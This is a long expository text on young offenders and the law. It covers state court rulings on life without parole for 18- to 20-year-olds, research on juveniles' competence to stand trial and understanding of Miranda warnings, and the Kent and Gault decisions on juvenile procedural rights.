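Washington extended this protection first, with Justice Gordon McCloud's lead opinion in *In the Matter of the Personal Restraint of Kurtis William Monschke* (2021). The Michigan Supreme Court followed in *People of Michigan v. Kemo Knicombi Parks* (2022), by four votes to three. The Massachusetts court also divided four to three in *Commonwealth vs. Sheldon Mattis* (2024), with Chief Justice Budd writing for the majority. In April 2025 the Michigan court extended *Parks* in *People v. Taylor* and *People v. Czarnecki*.

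| Ruling | Ages covered | What the court forbade | Scientific record |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Monschke* (Washington, 2021) | 18–20 | Automatic life without parole | Published studies cited by the parties |
| *Parks* (Michigan, 2022) | 18 | Automatic life without parole | Published research, with no hearing on the science |
| *Mattis* (Massachusetts, 2024) | 18–20 | Any sentence of life without parole | Four expert witnesses and a judge's findings of fact |
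| *Taylor* and *Czarnecki* (Michigan, 2025) | 19–20 | Automatic life without parole | The same body of research as *Parks* |

The Washington prisoners were unsympathetic test cases. Dwayne Bartholomew, twenty, told his brother he would "leave no witnesses", then robbed a laundromat and shot an attendant dead. Kurtis Monschke, nineteen, associated with white supremacists and helped beat a homeless man to death with a baseball bat. Gordon McCloud argued that the age of eighteen had little to do with maturity. Twenty-one was the usual age of majority in America until 1942, when Congress lowered the draft age because it needed soldiers. The voting age was lowered in 1971, and most states then lowered the age of majority.

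She also relied on *Hall v. Florida* (2014), in which the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Florida could not treat an IQ score above 70 as conclusive proof that a prisoner was not intellectually disabled and could be executed. She thought a birthday was as crude a measure of maturity as a single test score is of intellectual disability. The comparison is fair, but it counts against any fixed age, including twenty-one.

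The state replied that since nobody can measure one person's maturity, the legislature may as well draw the line. Gordon McCloud thought that differences between individuals were why judges needed discretion. Justice Owens, dissenting, pointed out that the same court had banned life without parole for juveniles in 2018 partly because judges could not reliably tell passing immaturity from permanent corruption. She saw no reason to expect them to do better with twenty-year-olds. This is a good criticism of the hearings, but it does not justify the automatic sentence, under which nobody tries to tell immaturity from corruption.

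Chief Justice González supplied the fifth vote in *Monschke* but used a different legal route to reopen the old sentences, which left some doubt about how much the case had settled. The Washington Supreme Court removed most of that doubt in *In re Schoenhals* (2025), when it unanimously held the automatic sentence unconstitutional for a man who had murdered at twenty. The justices still disagreed about the reasoning.

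Kemo Parks was eighteen when he handed a gun to his older cousin, who shot a man in a store's parking lot. The Michigan Supreme Court compared his sentence with the gravity of the crime and with other sentences in Michigan and elsewhere, and asked whether it served rehabilitation. The majority stressed that an eighteen-year-old will spend more of his life in prison than an older man given the same sentence. Justice Clement, writing for the dissenters, replied that eighteen-year-olds can generally understand how serious murder is. That is true, but the majority was relying on their weak self-control and susceptibility to pressure rather than a lack of understanding.

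The research in *Parks* concerned late adolescence in general, so it gave no reason to stop at eighteen. The ruling stopped there because Parks was eighteen, and three years later the court extended the rule to nineteen- and twenty-year-olds. In June 2026 the Michigan Court of Appeals held that the rule does not cover life sentences with a chance of parole. A month later, *Eads* protected people up to twenty from some very long minimum terms. A young adult's protection in Michigan now depends a good deal on the form of his sentence, which may have little bearing on when he will get out.

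### The evidence in *Mattis*

In Boston in 2011, Sheldon Mattis, who had turned eighteen about eight months earlier, thought fourteen-year-old Kimoni Elliott belonged to a rival gang. He gave a gun to seventeen-year-old Nyasani Watt and told him "to go handle that". Watt rode a bicycle up behind Elliott and his friend Jaivon Blake and shot them both, killing Blake. Watt received a life sentence with a chance of parole after fifteen years, and Mattis received life without parole.

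Massachusetts had banned life without parole for juveniles in 2013, in *Diatchenko v. District Attorney*. Before deciding whether to extend the ban, the state's highest court sent Mattis's case back for evidence about brain development after age seventeen. The neuroscientist Adriana Galván and the psychologist Robert Kinscherff testified for Mattis, and his lawyers added a transcript of Steinberg's testimony from a similar case. The prosecution called Stephen Morse, the critic of "brain overclaim".

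The Massachusetts Superior Court's *Findings of Fact on Brain Development and Social Behavior* (2022) resulted from this record. As Budd summarized it, the judge made four main findings about people aged eighteen to twenty:

1. In emotionally arousing situations, they control their impulses about as poorly as people of sixteen and seventeen.
2. They take more risks in pursuit of rewards than either younger or older people.
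3. Peers influence them more than they influence people over twenty-one.
4. Their brains are more plastic, meaning more easily changed by experience, so they have a greater capacity to change.

Morse agreed that the prefrontal cortex goes on developing until the early to mid-twenties, and that most adolescents who commit serious crimes will stop. Neither side disputed these findings, and the dissenting justices accepted them too. But the finding about the prefrontal cortex goes further than the threat experiment by Cohen and colleagues, one of the studies in the record, in which people aged 18 to 21 fell about halfway between younger teenagers and older adults.

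The findings also fit some murders better than others. The experts said that emerging adults function much more like older adults in calm conditions, and the jury convicted Mattis partly on the ground of deliberate premeditation. But the shooting came a few minutes after his conversation with Elliott, and a young man who thinks he has met a rival may stay agitated that long. Peer influence is a weaker excuse for Mattis because he urged a younger friend to shoot.

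The prosecution asked the court to keep life without parole available after an individual hearing, as Washington and Michigan do, but Budd and her colleagues refused. Justice Kafker explained the refusal best, in a concurring opinion. *Diatchenko* had ruled out hearings for juveniles because no judge could confidently find that someone whose brain had not yet matured was beyond reform. If the same is true at twenty, a hearing at that age would require the same impossible finding. The remedy is only a chance of parole. Mattis can apply after fifteen years, while someone who commits premeditated murder at twenty today must serve at least twenty-five.

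### The dissents

Justice Lowy, joined by Justices Cypher and Georges, began with the principle that the Massachusetts legislature sets punishments and a court may interfere only if a sentence is so disproportionate that it "shocks the conscience". That test depends on contemporary standards of decency, and Lowy thought statutes were the best evidence of those standards. Since 1973 the legislature had defined an adult as anyone eighteen or older. It had also ended juvenile court protection at eighteen and made life without parole automatic for adults who commit first-degree murder.

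Budd pointed to other laws that treat people under twenty-one differently. In Massachusetts they may vote, serve on juries and sign contracts, but they may not buy alcohol or tobacco, gamble or join the police. Kafker noted that the forbidden activities involve risk and peer pressure, both at issue in the case, and quoted legislators who talked about immature brains. Lowy answered that none of these laws concerned murder. A state task force had proposed special treatment for offenders aged eighteen to twenty-four but excluded murder from every proposal. Lowy's argument is stronger. A ban on selling beer to a twenty-year-old deprives him of little, and a legislature can support it without any view on how long he should spend in prison. Kafker himself mentioned that a federal highway funding law had led Massachusetts to raise its drinking age.

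The justices also counted other states' laws differently. Budd described Massachusetts as one of only ten states that required life without parole for first-degree murderers of this age. Her count left out twelve states where the sentence is the mandatory alternative to death, which does not suggest leniency. By Lowy's count, thirty-six jurisdictions allowed the sentence for emerging adults, and no court anywhere had banned it outright. He added that a state which requires the sentence for nobody has expressed no view about nineteen-year-olds. Budd's example of Canada has the same weakness, because its supreme court had rejected such sentences for offenders of every age. Her example of the United Kingdom was out of date, because since 2022 judges in England and Wales have been able to order someone who murdered at eighteen to twenty to stay in prison for life in exceptionally serious cases.

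Lowy next argued that the earlier rulings did not apply. *Diatchenko* concerned juveniles, a group the legislature had already defined, and the court had used science only to decide how to treat them. In *Mattis*, he said, the court was using science to create a group. He asked what would stop it from doing the same for people with dementia, a brain tumor or an IQ just above the cutoff for intellectual disability. The danger seems smaller than Lowy feared, because criminal courts already treat many such conditions as reasons for a lighter sentence. An automatic sentence is unusual because it prevents judges from considering them.

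His best argument was that many of the studies in the record cannot show a change between twenty and twenty-one, because they put people aged 18 to 21 in one group, as Cohen and colleagues and Icenogle and colleagues did, or used 18 to 22. Mattis had first asked for protection up to his twenty-second birthday, and lowered the limit to twenty-one after the court paired his case with another. Budd conceded that the traits of youth may persist past twenty-one, but said that science was only part of the test and that she saw no social consensus for protecting older people. Her answer is coherent, but it makes the upper limit depend on the alcohol and gambling laws, the weakest part of her case.

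Lowy would also have given more weight to the crime itself. He wanted to keep an older three-part test that considers the offense and the offender, the penalties for more serious crimes in the same state, and the penalties for the same crime in other states. He thought that because murder takes a life whatever the killer's age, a legislature could reasonably punish it with the state's harshest sentence.

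Justice Cypher, writing separately, noted that the Massachusetts constitution expressly forbids judges to exercise legislative power. She could find no earlier case in which judges, rather than legislators, had distinguished emerging adults from other adults. She doubted that brain scans could explain why people make the choices they do, and she found it hard to call anyone, at any age, incapable of change. If the capacity for reform is enough to rule out life without parole, it rules out that sentence for everyone, so the case for a special rule for emerging adults has to rest mainly on their being less to blame.

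Cypher also feared that if twenty-year-olds are considered too immature for full blame, someone may argue that mature minors cannot make their own medical and reproductive decisions. The difference between calm and heated decisions resolves much of this concern, though legislators may ignore it. She cited Buss's idea that legal expectations help to form young people, so they may behave less responsibly if the law expects less of them. She offered no evidence that this happens with murder, and probably few nineteen-year-olds know the parole rules.

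### Why federal courts stay at eighteen

Federal judges have mostly treated the question as closed. A federal trial judge in Connecticut held that an automatic sentence of life without parole for an eighteen-year-old violated the Eighth Amendment, but the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ruling in 2020 (*Washington State Supreme Court Finds Mandatory Life Without Parole Sentences Unconstitutional*, Columbia Journal of Law and Social Problems, 2021). The Supreme Court drew the line at eighteen in *Roper* and repeated it in *Miller*, and lower courts cannot move it. The Michigan Supreme Court accepted that Parks would lose under the Eighth Amendment for this reason.

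New research alone is unlikely to change this. Kennedy knew that some people mature later when he chose eighteen, so evidence that many do doesn't contradict him. The Supreme Court also looks for a national consensus, and three states fall far short of one. State judges have more freedom, partly because some state constitutions are worded differently. Massachusetts and Michigan forbid punishments that are cruel *or* unusual, and Washington forbids cruel punishment even if it isn't unusual.

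### What legislatures have done

Legislatures can set an age that no constitution requires. California gives most prisoners who offended at twenty-five or younger a special parole hearing after fifteen to twenty-five years, at which the board must give weight to their youth. The law excludes people sentenced to life without parole for a crime committed at eighteen or later, and the California Supreme Court upheld that exclusion in *People v. Hardin* (2024). A man who murdered at twenty-five can therefore get a youth hearing when one who committed a more serious murder at nineteen cannot. Illinois ended life without parole for most offenders under twenty-one from January 2024, but they must serve forty years before a review. Wyoming offers some youthful offenders under thirty reduced or alternative sentences.

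A few states have considered moving young adults into juvenile court. Vermont began doing so with most eighteen-year-olds in 2020, but it keeps the most serious charges in adult court and has repeatedly postponed adding nineteen-year-olds. Legislators tend to be lenient toward young adults except when the crime is grave, while the state court rulings protect only those convicted of the gravest crimes. Both choices make sense, because voters are more willing to forgive lesser crimes such as burglary, and constitutional courts usually step in only when a punishment is extreme.

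Since 1953, Germany's juvenile courts have heard the cases of defendants aged eighteen to twenty, and they apply juvenile law if the defendant was still developing like a juvenile or the offense was typical of youth. They apply it in roughly two-thirds of cases. The usual maximum sentence for this age group under juvenile law is ten years, or fifteen for the worst murders. In the Netherlands, judges have been able since 2014 to impose juvenile penalties on people up to twenty-two because of their personality or the circumstances of the crime, but they use this power sparingly.

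It is hard to tell how well these systems work, because German and Dutch judges choose who gets juvenile treatment, and the people they choose may differ from the rest in their chances of reoffending. Kafker reported that the Massachusetts parole board had granted parole to 74 percent of the juveniles who were serving life without parole at the time of *Diatchenko* and have since had hearings. This is limited evidence about release, because it shows that the board thought most of them had changed, but not how they behaved afterward or how people who killed at twenty would do.

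### The argument for twenty-five

Flaherty, in *Between Juveniles and Adults* (2026), argues that the reasoning of *Mattis* leads to protection through age twenty-five. Impulsiveness and susceptibility to peers persist past twenty-one, and the science shows no sharp difference between people of twenty-one and twenty-five. Of the people sentenced to life without parole between 1995 and 2017, 40 percent were under twenty-six at conviction. The most common age at conviction was twenty-three, which means about twenty-two at the time of the crime, so a line at twenty-one would leave out the largest age group.

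The evidence for a cutoff at twenty-five is mixed. Brain scans do not show that development finishes at that age, and different traits suggest different cutoffs. Steinberg testified that maturation is largely complete between twenty-two and twenty-five. The judge in *Mattis* found that reward-seeking was already lower after twenty-one, while psychosocial scores in the eleven-country study were still rising at thirty.

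Flaherty's reasoning also sets no upper age limit. If seventeen- and eighteen-year-olds deserve the same protection because there is no sharp difference between them, so do twenty-five- and twenty-six-year-olds, and repeating the argument eventually extends the protection to everyone. Owens asked in *Monschke* where the redrawing of the age line would stop. Cypher imagined a defendant who kills one day before turning twenty-one and keeps a chance of parole that he would have lost by killing a day later.

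Even if people mature gradually, a legislature can have good reason to draw a line at one age. It can err by condemning someone to die in prison who was too immature to deserve it, or by allowing a parole hearing to someone mature enough to deserve that sentence. Let *c* be the harm of the first mistake, *d* the harm of the second, and *p* the share of offenders at a given age who are too immature. Protecting offenders of that age does less expected harm than not protecting them when *p* × *c* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *d*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *d* / (*c* + *d*).

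Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of murderers are too immature at eighteen, 45 percent at twenty, 30 percent at twenty-two and 15 percent at twenty-five. If wrongly condemning someone is as bad as wrongly sparing them, an age should be protected when more than 50 percent are too immature, and of these ages only eighteen qualifies. If wrongly condemning someone is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25 percent and protection reaches twenty-two. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent and protection reaches twenty-five. Each weighting of the two mistakes gives a definite age limit, even though immaturity declines gradually.

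Nobody knows the percentages, and people will disagree about the harms, but the formula still helps explain why the age cutoff might differ between punishments. Wrongly allowing a parole hearing does limited damage because the board can refuse release, though Owens was right that victims' families suffer each time a case reopens. Wrongly imposing life without parole can take fifty years of someone's life. This supports a higher cutoff for that sentence than for a five-year term, where excessive leniency and excessive severity are closer in harm. On these grounds, twenty-five is defensible for life without parole, but so is twenty-three or thirty. Anyone who considers wrongly imposing the sentence harmful enough will oppose it at every age.

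Justice Bernstein, who joined the majority in *Parks*, suggested replacing the fixed age cutoff with a presumption that shifts with age, so that some older offenders could seek the same protection by showing other signs of reduced blame. This approach, like the age-based burdens of proof that Faigman and Geiser propose, would help an unusually immature man of twenty-six only if judges could assess his maturity at the time of the crime.

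## Testing whether a young defendant can take part in the trial

Adjudicative competence, the ability to follow the proceedings and help in the defense, is easier to assess than maturity at the time of a crime, because a psychologist can ask the defendant what he understands now. If he is not competent, the court stops the case, at least for a while, rather than lowering his sentence. This leaves open whether he committed the crime and how much blame he deserves.

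### The *Dusky* test

The legal test for competence to stand trial comes from the case of an adult. Milton Dusky was 33 and had schizophrenia, according to a University of Virginia summary of the case. The trial judge found him fit for trial because he knew where he was and remembered some of what had happened. In *Dusky v. United States* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough. A defendant must be able to consult his lawyer "with a reasonable degree of rational understanding", and must have "a rational as well as factual understanding of the proceedings against him". Because it would be hard to determine whether Dusky had met this standard more than a year earlier, the justices ordered a hearing on his present competence, and a new trial if he was found competent.

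Psychologists commonly divide the test into four abilities. *Functional Deficits in Juveniles Evaluated for Adjudicative Competence* (Riggs Romaine, 2022) lists them as factual understanding, rational appreciation, assisting a lawyer and making decisions. A boy with factual understanding can explain that a prosecutor tries to prove the charge. He needs rational appreciation to see that the prosecutor in his own case is working against him, even if the prosecutor is friendly. He must also be able to tell his lawyer where he was on the night of the alleged crime and decide whether to take a plea offer.

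Suppose that a boy of thirteen burns down a barn after his thirty-year-old cousin spends weeks talking him into it. The police solve the crime when the boy is sixteen. By then he can explain the charge, trusts his lawyer and can compare a plea offer with the risk of a trial. He is competent, so the case goes ahead, but he still deserves a lighter sentence because of his age at the time and the pressure on him. His cousin has meanwhile suffered a head injury and within minutes forgets what his lawyer tells him. The cousin is fully to blame for the fire, but the court cannot try him unless he recovers. If he never does, it will probably have to drop the charges.

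Juvenile courts ignored competence to stand trial for most of the twentieth century. In *The Restatement of Law on Juveniles’ Adjudicative Competence and Rights in Interrogation*, the psychologist Grisso (2024) writes that this changed in the 1990s, when harsher juvenile laws led defense lawyers to raise the issue more often. By 2010 every state except Oklahoma recognized the competence requirement in juvenile court, and Oklahoma followed in 2015.

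### The MacArthur study

The harsher laws also sent younger defendants to adult courts, and nobody had good data on whether they could follow the proceedings. In *Juveniles’ Competence to Stand Trial*, Grisso, Steinberg and colleagues (2003) tested 927 people aged 11 to 17 and 466 aged 18 to 24 in Los Angeles, Philadelphia, northern Florida and Virginia. The research is usually called the MacArthur study, after the foundation that supported it. About half of each age group were in juvenile detention or jail. The others came from similar neighborhoods, faced no charges and had never spent a night in custody. If the same age difference appeared in both halves, it could not be due only to the kind of teenager who gets arrested.

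Participants answered 22 questions from a structured interview designed for adult defendants. One set tested whether they understood trials and a defendant's rights. A second tested whether they could pick out information that would help a defense and reason about it. A third, on appreciation, tested for beliefs distorted by mental illness, and the researchers gave it less weight because few participants were seriously mentally ill. Participants counted as significantly impaired if they scored at least 1.5 standard deviations below the average for adult defendants who were presumed competent.

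| Age | Impaired understanding | Impaired reasoning | Impaired on either or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | 20% | 16% | 30% |
| 14–15 | 13% | 9% | 19% |
| 16–17 | 7% | Under 7% | 12% |
| 18–24 | 7% | Under 7% | 12% |

On a bell curve, about 7 percent of people fall below a cutoff of this kind on any one scale, so a group of competent defendants would produce a figure of roughly 12 percent on two scales. The 12 percent for young adults in the right-hand column therefore does not mean that 12 percent of them are unfit for trial. The gaps between age groups are more informative. Impairment was 18 percentage points more common at ages 11 to 13 than among young adults, and 7 points more common at 14 and 15. Grisso and colleagues warn against treating any of these figures as rates of legal incompetence, but they conclude that about a third of the youngest group were as impaired as mentally ill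 adults whom court examiners would probably call incompetent.

Intelligence made a large difference as well. More than half of the 11- to 13-year-olds with an IQ between 60 and 74 were impaired, as were about 40 percent of the 14- and 15-year-olds in that range. About two-thirds of the detained participants aged 15 or younger had an IQ below 90. Earlier experience of the courts did not improve performance. The interview left out some abilities that matter at a trial, such as whether a defendant can help reconstruct the events. A lawyer needs a true account from a client, much as an investigator would need one from an AI agent.

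The researchers then told participants three stories about a person in legal trouble and asked what that person should do. About half of the 11- to 13-year-olds thought it best to confess to the police, compared with a fifth of the young adults. Seventy-four percent of the youngest group would have accepted a plea deal that required testimony against others, compared with half of the young adults. More than three-quarters of every group would have told their own lawyer everything, and age made no difference to this choice.

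Confessing or taking a deal isn't always a mistake, so participants' reasons are better evidence of immaturity. The youngest group named fewer risks and fewer long-term consequences, but the differences were small. They named an average of 3.0 risks, and the adults named 3.3. More surprisingly, when the researchers told participants who had chosen to confess that friends recommended silence, adults were more likely than adolescents to switch. Perhaps a police officer influences a twelve-year-old more than absent friends do. None of this would make a defendant incompetent under *Dusky*, since defendants may make shortsighted choices if they understand them.

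Later research mostly supports the age pattern. However, *The use of the MacCAT-CA with adolescents* (2009) reanalyzed the MacArthur data and found that several questions, including some about juries, were harder for adolescents than for adults with the same underlying ability. The original figures may therefore overstate the gap somewhat. Warren, Aaron and colleagues, in *Correlates of Adjudicative Competence Among Psychiatrically Impaired Juveniles*, gave the same interview to 120 boys aged 10 to 17 in psychiatric hospitals. Their scores also differed with age, but most did relatively well.

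Riggs Romaine studied 277 young people in Massachusetts whose competence a court had questioned. Examiners judged only 20 percent of those aged 12 or younger competent, compared with 46 to 65 percent in the older groups. These rates are much worse than the MacArthur figures, as one would expect, since courts order an evaluation only when somebody already doubts the defendant's competence. The study also shows why *Dusky* requires more than factual understanding. Depending on the subject, 9 to 33 percent of the young people who had all the relevant facts right still could not apply them rationally to their own situation.

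### How examiners assess competence

The defense lawyer usually asks for a competence evaluation, though many lawyers hesitate. Grisso cites a study in which juvenile defense lawyers had doubts about their clients' competence in about 10 percent of cases and raised the issue in only half of those. Lawyers may fear that an evaluation will keep a client in detention longer than a conviction would.

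Once the judge orders an evaluation, a psychologist or psychiatrist interviews the defendant, reads school and medical records, and may watch him talk with his lawyer. If he cannot explain something, the examiner teaches it and checks later whether he has grasped it. This matters because ignorance is much easier to fix than an inability to learn. In Riggs Romaine's sample, 71 percent of those who eventually understood plea bargains had needed them explained first. The examiner then has to work out whether any remaining problem comes from mental illness, intellectual disability, immaturity or something else. The judge makes the final decision and nearly always agrees with the examiner.

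Competence evaluations are weakest at identifying immaturity as the reason a young defendant can't take part in the trial. According to Grisso, researchers have measures of impulsiveness, foresight and independence from others, but nobody has validated them for assessing an individual young person in a court case. Only five of the 277 Massachusetts reports mentioned whether the young person thought about the short or the long term. Even so, anyone who doubts a competence report can have a second examiner ask the defendant the same questions.

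### After a finding of incompetence

In most studies, between 25 and 40 percent of the juveniles evaluated are found incompetent to stand trial. Courts speak of restoring competence in adults, typically with medication, but an eleven-year-old who has never understood a trial has no earlier competence to restore. Programs for juveniles therefore teach them about trials and treat any mental disorder, which is called remediation.

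The Supreme Court held in *Jackson v. Indiana* (1972) that a state may not hold a defendant indefinitely while it waits for him to become competent. If he makes no progress within a reasonable time, the state must release him or use the ordinary procedure for committing him to a hospital. State time limits for juveniles range from two months to a few years, with one year the most common, and courts typically dismiss the charges when the time runs out. Grisso reports success rates of 57 to 91 percent for helping defendants become competent, but most states publish no figures and many have no organized program.

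In *The Role of Community-Based Supportive Services in Remediating Juvenile Adjudicative Competence*, Riggs Romaine, Williamson-Butler and colleagues (2025) followed 73 young people in Massachusetts whom examiners had considered incompetent to stand trial. The young people received ordinary schooling and mental health care but no lessons aimed at competence. Examiners later judged 22 of them competent, or 30 percent, compared with 69 and 76 percent in two earlier studies. The lack of lessons probably explains part of the difference, though the Massachusetts group may also have included harder cases.

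Courts without a program sometimes just wait for a child to mature. In this sample, youths who remained incompetent had gone longer between evaluations than those who improved. That does not prove that waiting is useless, because youths who become competent leave the process while the others return for further evaluations. But those who improved were no older than those who didn't, and they had higher IQs, so a child with a low IQ may need much more than time to mature.

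### Whether immaturity alone should count

For decades many courts assumed that only mental illness or intellectual disability could make a juvenile incompetent. Grisso and colleagues argue that the cause should not matter, because the *Dusky* standard concerns what a defendant can do. A California appeals court agreed in *Timothy J. v. Superior Court* (2007). It saw no significant difference between an adult who functions like an eleven-year-old because of a disability and an ordinary eleven-year-old.

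*Dusky* seems to allow a court to find a child incompetent because of immaturity alone, and the serious objections are practical. No treatment can cure immaturity. Detaining a child until he grows up punishes him without a trial, and releasing him may endanger others. In a national survey published in 2007, only about a quarter of judges thought that immaturity alone should be enough for a finding of incompetence in juvenile court. Since then the law has moved toward accepting this ground. By 2020, fifteen states had written it into their statutes, and courts in many others had recognized it. Grisso notes that about a quarter of the 1,913 juveniles found incompetent in Virginia over roughly two decades had no significant mental disorder or intellectual disability.

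Grisso and colleagues propose, as a compromise, that juvenile courts use a lower standard than adult courts. A child who could not cope with an adult trial could still be tried in juvenile court if he understood its basic purpose and could communicate rationally with his lawyer. Few children would then be unfit for trial in any court. The lower standard is fair only if juvenile penalties stay much lighter than adult ones, but some states can hold a sixteen-year-old until he is twenty-one. Only Arkansas has a juvenile statute that requires greater ability for more serious charges.

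Many courts already judge juveniles' competence to stand trial by "juvenile norms", but haven't settled which group to compare them with. If courts compare them with children of the same age, an average eleven-year-old will always pass, however little he understands.

An age rule would avoid the comparison, but only seven states have one. Grisso thinks legislators are wise to be cautious about such rules, partly because they can lead to more evaluations and delays. That objection is fair against a presumption that prosecutors may rebut, but weak against a flat rule for children of ten and under, which would require no evaluations. Research suggests that almost none of these children are competent, yet about 80 percent of states allow them to be prosecuted.

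### Police questioning and *J.D.B.*

A confession can decide a case before anyone examines the defendant's competence. Under *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), police must tell a suspect in custody about his rights to silence and a lawyer before questioning him. A suspect is in custody if a reasonable person in his position would not feel free to leave.

In *J.D.B. v. North Carolina* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the "reasonable person" in the test for police custody should be a child when the suspect is one. A uniformed officer took J.D.B., a thirteen-year-old suspected of two break-ins, out of class to a closed conference room. Two officers and two school administrators were present for at least half an hour of questioning. Nobody gave him Miranda warnings or called his grandmother, who was his guardian. The assistant principal urged him to "do the right thing", and an investigator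 raised the possibility of juvenile detention. J.D.B. confessed before the investigator told him that he could refuse to answer and could leave.

The justices held, by five votes to four, that a child's age counts in deciding whether the child was in custody if the officer knew it or if it would have been obvious to a reasonable officer. Justice Sotomayor wrote that anyone who has been a child knows that children feel bound to submit when an adult would feel free to leave. The majority sent the case back to the state courts to decide whether J.D.B. had been in custody.

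Justice Alito objected that *Miranda* was valuable because police could apply it easily, and asked why intelligence, education or experience with the police should not count if age does. A reasonable answer is that an officer can judge age more easily than intelligence. He can usually see that a suspect is a child, or look up his age, as the investigator in this case did when he asked the school for J.D.B.'s date of birth.

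*J.D.B.* affects when police must give the warnings, but not whether a child understands them. A suspect can give up his rights only knowingly, intelligently and voluntarily, and judges decide whether he did so by looking at all the circumstances. Under *Fare v. Michael C.* (1979), these include a juvenile's age, experience, education, background and intelligence. Forty years of research support the use of age and intelligence. Grisso reports that people of 14 and younger understand the warnings less well than older adolescents, and that adolescents with lower IQs also understand them less well. But most studies have found no link between understanding and previous contact with the justice system, so a judge is probably mistaken to assume that a boy knows his rights because he has been arrested three times.

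Explaining children's rights in simpler words has not clearly improved their understanding, and the simpler wording still doesn't tell them what will happen if they talk or stay silent. Twenty states require a parent or another interested adult to be involved in at least some cases, but in one study more than two-thirds of parents gave their child no advice about whether to waive the rights. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, proposes that a waiver by a child aged 14 or younger be valid only if the child has first consulted a lawyer and the lawyer is present. Only three states have laws of this kind.

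Even with a lawyer beside him, a boy may understand every word of the warnings and still confess because he thinks he will get to go home. *Miller* allows a judge to consider such disadvantages at sentencing, but by then he may already have been convicted because of the confession.

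## Setting the procedural rights that accompany reduced blame: In re Gault

The juvenile court's founders promised children treatment instead of a criminal conviction, and in exchange the children gave up the protections of a criminal trial. By the mid-1960s, judges had held that children in juvenile court had no right to bail, to a jury, to stay silent or to confront their accusers. In some states they had no right to a lawyer either. The exchange could be fair only if the children received the treatment.

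### *Kent* and the missing treatment

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kent v. United States* (1966) cast doubt on that. Morris Kent was sixteen and on probation in Washington, D.C., when police matched his fingerprints to prints from an apartment where an intruder had robbed and raped a woman. They questioned him for about seven hours that day and again the next. His lawyer, expecting the juvenile court to consider sending Kent to adult court, asked for a hearing and for the court's file on him. He also offered to prove that hospital treatment could rehabilitate Kent. The judge did not respond, held no hearing, and signed an order stating that after "full investigation" he was giving up jurisdiction over the case.

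The juvenile court could have held Kent for only five years, until he turned 21. In adult court he faced a possible death sentence for rape. The jury found him not guilty of rape by reason of insanity but guilty of housebreaking and robbery, and he received 30 to 90 years.

Justice Fortas, writing for the majority, held that a juvenile court could not make such an important decision without a hearing, a lawyer for the child with access to the file, and a statement of reasons. A lower court had thought that a lawyer should not "denigrate" what the court's staff wrote about a child. Fortas replied that it was precisely the lawyer's job to challenge a report that was open to challenge.

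The ruling interpreted a District of Columbia statute, so it did not settle what the Constitution required of juvenile courts elsewhere. But Fortas warned that a child might receive "the worst of both worlds", with neither an adult's protections nor the care promised to children. He cited evidence that many juvenile courts lacked the staff and facilities to act as substitute parents, and the District had only one juvenile court judge when Kent's case arose.

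### Gerald Gault's telephone call

In June 1964 the sheriff of Gila County, Arizona, picked up fifteen-year-old Gerald Gault and his friend Ronald Lewis after a neighbor, Mrs. Cook, complained of a lewd telephone call. Gerald was already on probation because he had been with a boy who stole a wallet. His parents were at work, and nobody left them a message. That evening his mother found out where he was, after his older brother went looking for him. A probation officer named Flagg, who also ran the detention home, told her there would be a hearing the next afternoon.

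Flagg filed a petition stating that Gerald was a delinquent who needed the court's protection. It did not mention the telephone call, and the family did not see it for two months. The hearing took place in the judge's chambers. Nobody testified under oath or kept a record, and Mrs. Cook was absent. The judge asked Gerald about the call. His mother remembered him saying that he had only dialed the number and handed the telephone to Ronald. Flagg remembered him admitting that he made the remarks, and the judge remembered him admitting to one of them.

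The judge held a second hearing six days later. Mrs. Gault asked him to bring in Mrs. Cook, who might be able to say which boy had done the talking. He answered that "she didn't have to be present", and he never spoke to Mrs. Cook himself. Even Flagg agreed that Gerald did not admit the remarks at this hearing, though the judge thought Gerald had admitted some. The judge committed Gerald to the State Industrial School until he turned twenty-one, unless the authorities released him sooner.

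An adult who used such language to a woman faced a fine of $5 to $50 or up to two months in jail. Gerald faced up to six years in custody. Arizona allowed no appeal from juvenile court, so his parents filed for habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging unlawful detention. Under cross-examination, the judge could not name the section of the criminal code that Gerald had violated. The judge had also found Gerald "habitually involved in immoral matters", relying partly on a two-year-old report that he had stolen a baseball glove. That report had never led to a hearing because there was too little evidence.

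### Four rights and the reasons for them

In 1967 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Gaults. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking away anyone's liberty without due process of law, meaning fair procedure. Fortas, again writing for the majority, held that this requirement applies when a juvenile court decides whether a child is delinquent, if that finding could send him to an institution. Arizona called the institution a school, but the requirement still applied because Gerald would live there among guards and could not leave. The ruling gave children four rights.

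1. *Written notice of the specific charges, early enough to prepare a defense.* Arizona's courts had defended vague petitions as a way to keep a child's mistakes private. Fortas pointed out that telling the family the facts at the hearing hid nothing from the public and only left them less time to answer.
2. *A lawyer, at public expense if the family cannot pay.* Arizona had relied on the probation officer to protect the child's interests, but Flagg had filed the petition, ran the place where Gerald was locked up and was a witness against him. A lawyer could also have raised a real legal question, because the statute prohibited vulgar language in a woman's "presence or hearing" and the judge was unsure how it applied to a telephone call.
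3. *The right to stay silent.* Arizona argued that confessing was good for a child and began his treatment. Fortas answered that children often confess falsely, and that a child who is coaxed into confessing and then locked up will probably feel tricked. He described a New York case in which police obtained a detailed confession to rape from a twelve-year-old who had been in the locked ward of a mental hospital at the time of the attacks.
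4. *The right to confront sworn witnesses and cross-examine them.* Without a valid confession there was no evidence against Gerald except Mrs. Cook's complaint, and the judge had heard it only secondhand.

Fortas thought that juvenile courts could grant these rights and still keep children apart from adult criminals, seal their records and avoid calling them criminals. He also doubted that informality had achieved much. Half of the country's juvenile court judges had no undergraduate degree, and between 80 and 90 percent had no psychologist or psychiatrist available to them. In Washington, about two-thirds of the sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds whom police referred to the juvenile court in 1966 had been there before. These figures weaken the claim that children were getting something valuable in return for giving up their rights, though they do not show that lawyers would reduce crime.

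New York supplied better evidence that procedure matters. Most children there had lawyers, and in one year its courts dismissed 2,242 of 10,755 boys' cases, about 21 percent, because the evidence at the hearing did not prove the charge. Courts with looser rules would presumably have dismissed some of those cases too, but it is hard to believe they would have dismissed all of them.

### Harlan, Stewart and the fear of a criminal trial

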